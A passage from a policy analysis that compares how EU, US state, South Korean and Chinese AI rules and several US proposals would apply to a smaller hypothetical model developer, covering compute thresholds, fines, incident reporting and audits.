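In the EU, B has nearly the same duties as A. It must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. It must also test the model, reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher, which for B is €15 million. If the Commission ever imposed the maximum, B, the smaller company, would lose more than a seventh of its yearly revenue, while A would lose 3%.

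B has no duties under the frontier-model laws of the three American states. California and Illinois encourage frontier developers to report incidents involving their smaller models, but B is not a frontier developer because it has no frontier model. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three state laws as a de facto national standard. That description is fair for A, but B does not have to follow the standard.

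B could cross the American threshold without training a new model, because computation used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning counts toward it. If B used slightly more than another 5 × 10^25 operations on them, it would have to publish a basic report with each release and report critical incidents. It would not need a framework, because its revenue is below $500 million. The state laws also set no fine for a developer of its size that fails to report.

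South Korea's safety duties start at 10^26 FLOP, so they do not apply to B's model either. If B has no office in the country, it might have to appoint a local representative, because its AI revenue is probably well above 10 billion won (about $6.6 million). It would have further duties if it sold a high-impact system, such as software for screening loan applicants. China's rules do not depend on compute, so B's chatbot would have to pass the same review as A's. Under Trump's order, B could ask the NSA to assess its model, and a small model could qualify if it were very good at hacking.

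Suppose B's model turns out to give useful help with a pathogen. Only the EU's rules clearly require B to have looked for this danger and to reduce it, and only the Commission has a power in force designed for taking such a model off the market. In the United States, B could face a lawsuit or a consumer-protection case, but probably only after someone was hurt or misled. Chinese officials could close B's service in China, although their test sets no passing score for biological weapons.

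Most American proposals would not change this. SB 1047, the original RAISE Act and the FRONTIER Act all set their threshold at 10^26 operations. The FRONTIER Act's emergency power has the same threshold, so the commerce secretary could not use it against B however dangerous the model was. CSIS recommends that American legislators consider a power to designate smaller models, and B's case is the best argument for such a power.

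Two other proposals might apply to B. Michigan's bill would cover a model that cost more than $5 million in computing, as B's almost certainly did, but only if B had also spent over $100 million on models in the previous year. That is more than B's revenue, though a start-up with rich investors might spend that much. The licence that Senators Blumenthal and Hawley proposed in 2023 was for models "such as GPT-4", and B's model took more than twice as much computing to train as GPT-4. The 2023 cap would also forbid B's model, which took 50 times the limit of 10^24 FLOP to train.

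### Is the EU always stricter?

The two cases support most of the usual claims about the EU. Its rules cover more models, harms and incidents than any American state's, and its fines are much larger. The Commission can take a model off the market, which no state official can do. CSIS also concludes that the EU rules cover more models, risks and harms. Fine finds that the EU and Californian laws have little in common beyond being governance frameworks.

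But some American laws and proposals are stricter than the EU's. After a death, signatories to the EU's code have ten days to report, while New York and Illinois will allow 72 hours. The states' laws explicitly mention internal use, while it is debatable whether the EU's articles cover it. SB 1047 would have gone well beyond the EU on shutdowns and cloud companies. Experts told CSIS that even firm European supporters of AI safety would have found that bill too burdensome at the time.

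Audits are the hardest measure to compare. The AI Act does not require companies to hire an outside reviewer. The EU's code of practice does, but with exceptions. Illinois will require annual audits with no exceptions from 2028. Cooley therefore places Illinois ahead of the EU in moving from self-reporting to verification.

That is true of what the statutes require of companies, but the two checks have different purposes. An Illinois auditor checks whether the company kept its promises, while an outside evaluator under the EU's code examines the model itself for dangers such as help with weapons. The AI Office can also send its own experts, which Cooley's comparison leaves out. If A had published a vague framework and followed it, the Illinois auditor could find no fault even though a European evaluator found that the model helped novices make a pathogen. The Illinois auditor would be more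 likely than the European evaluator to notice if A had promised careful tests and skipped them.
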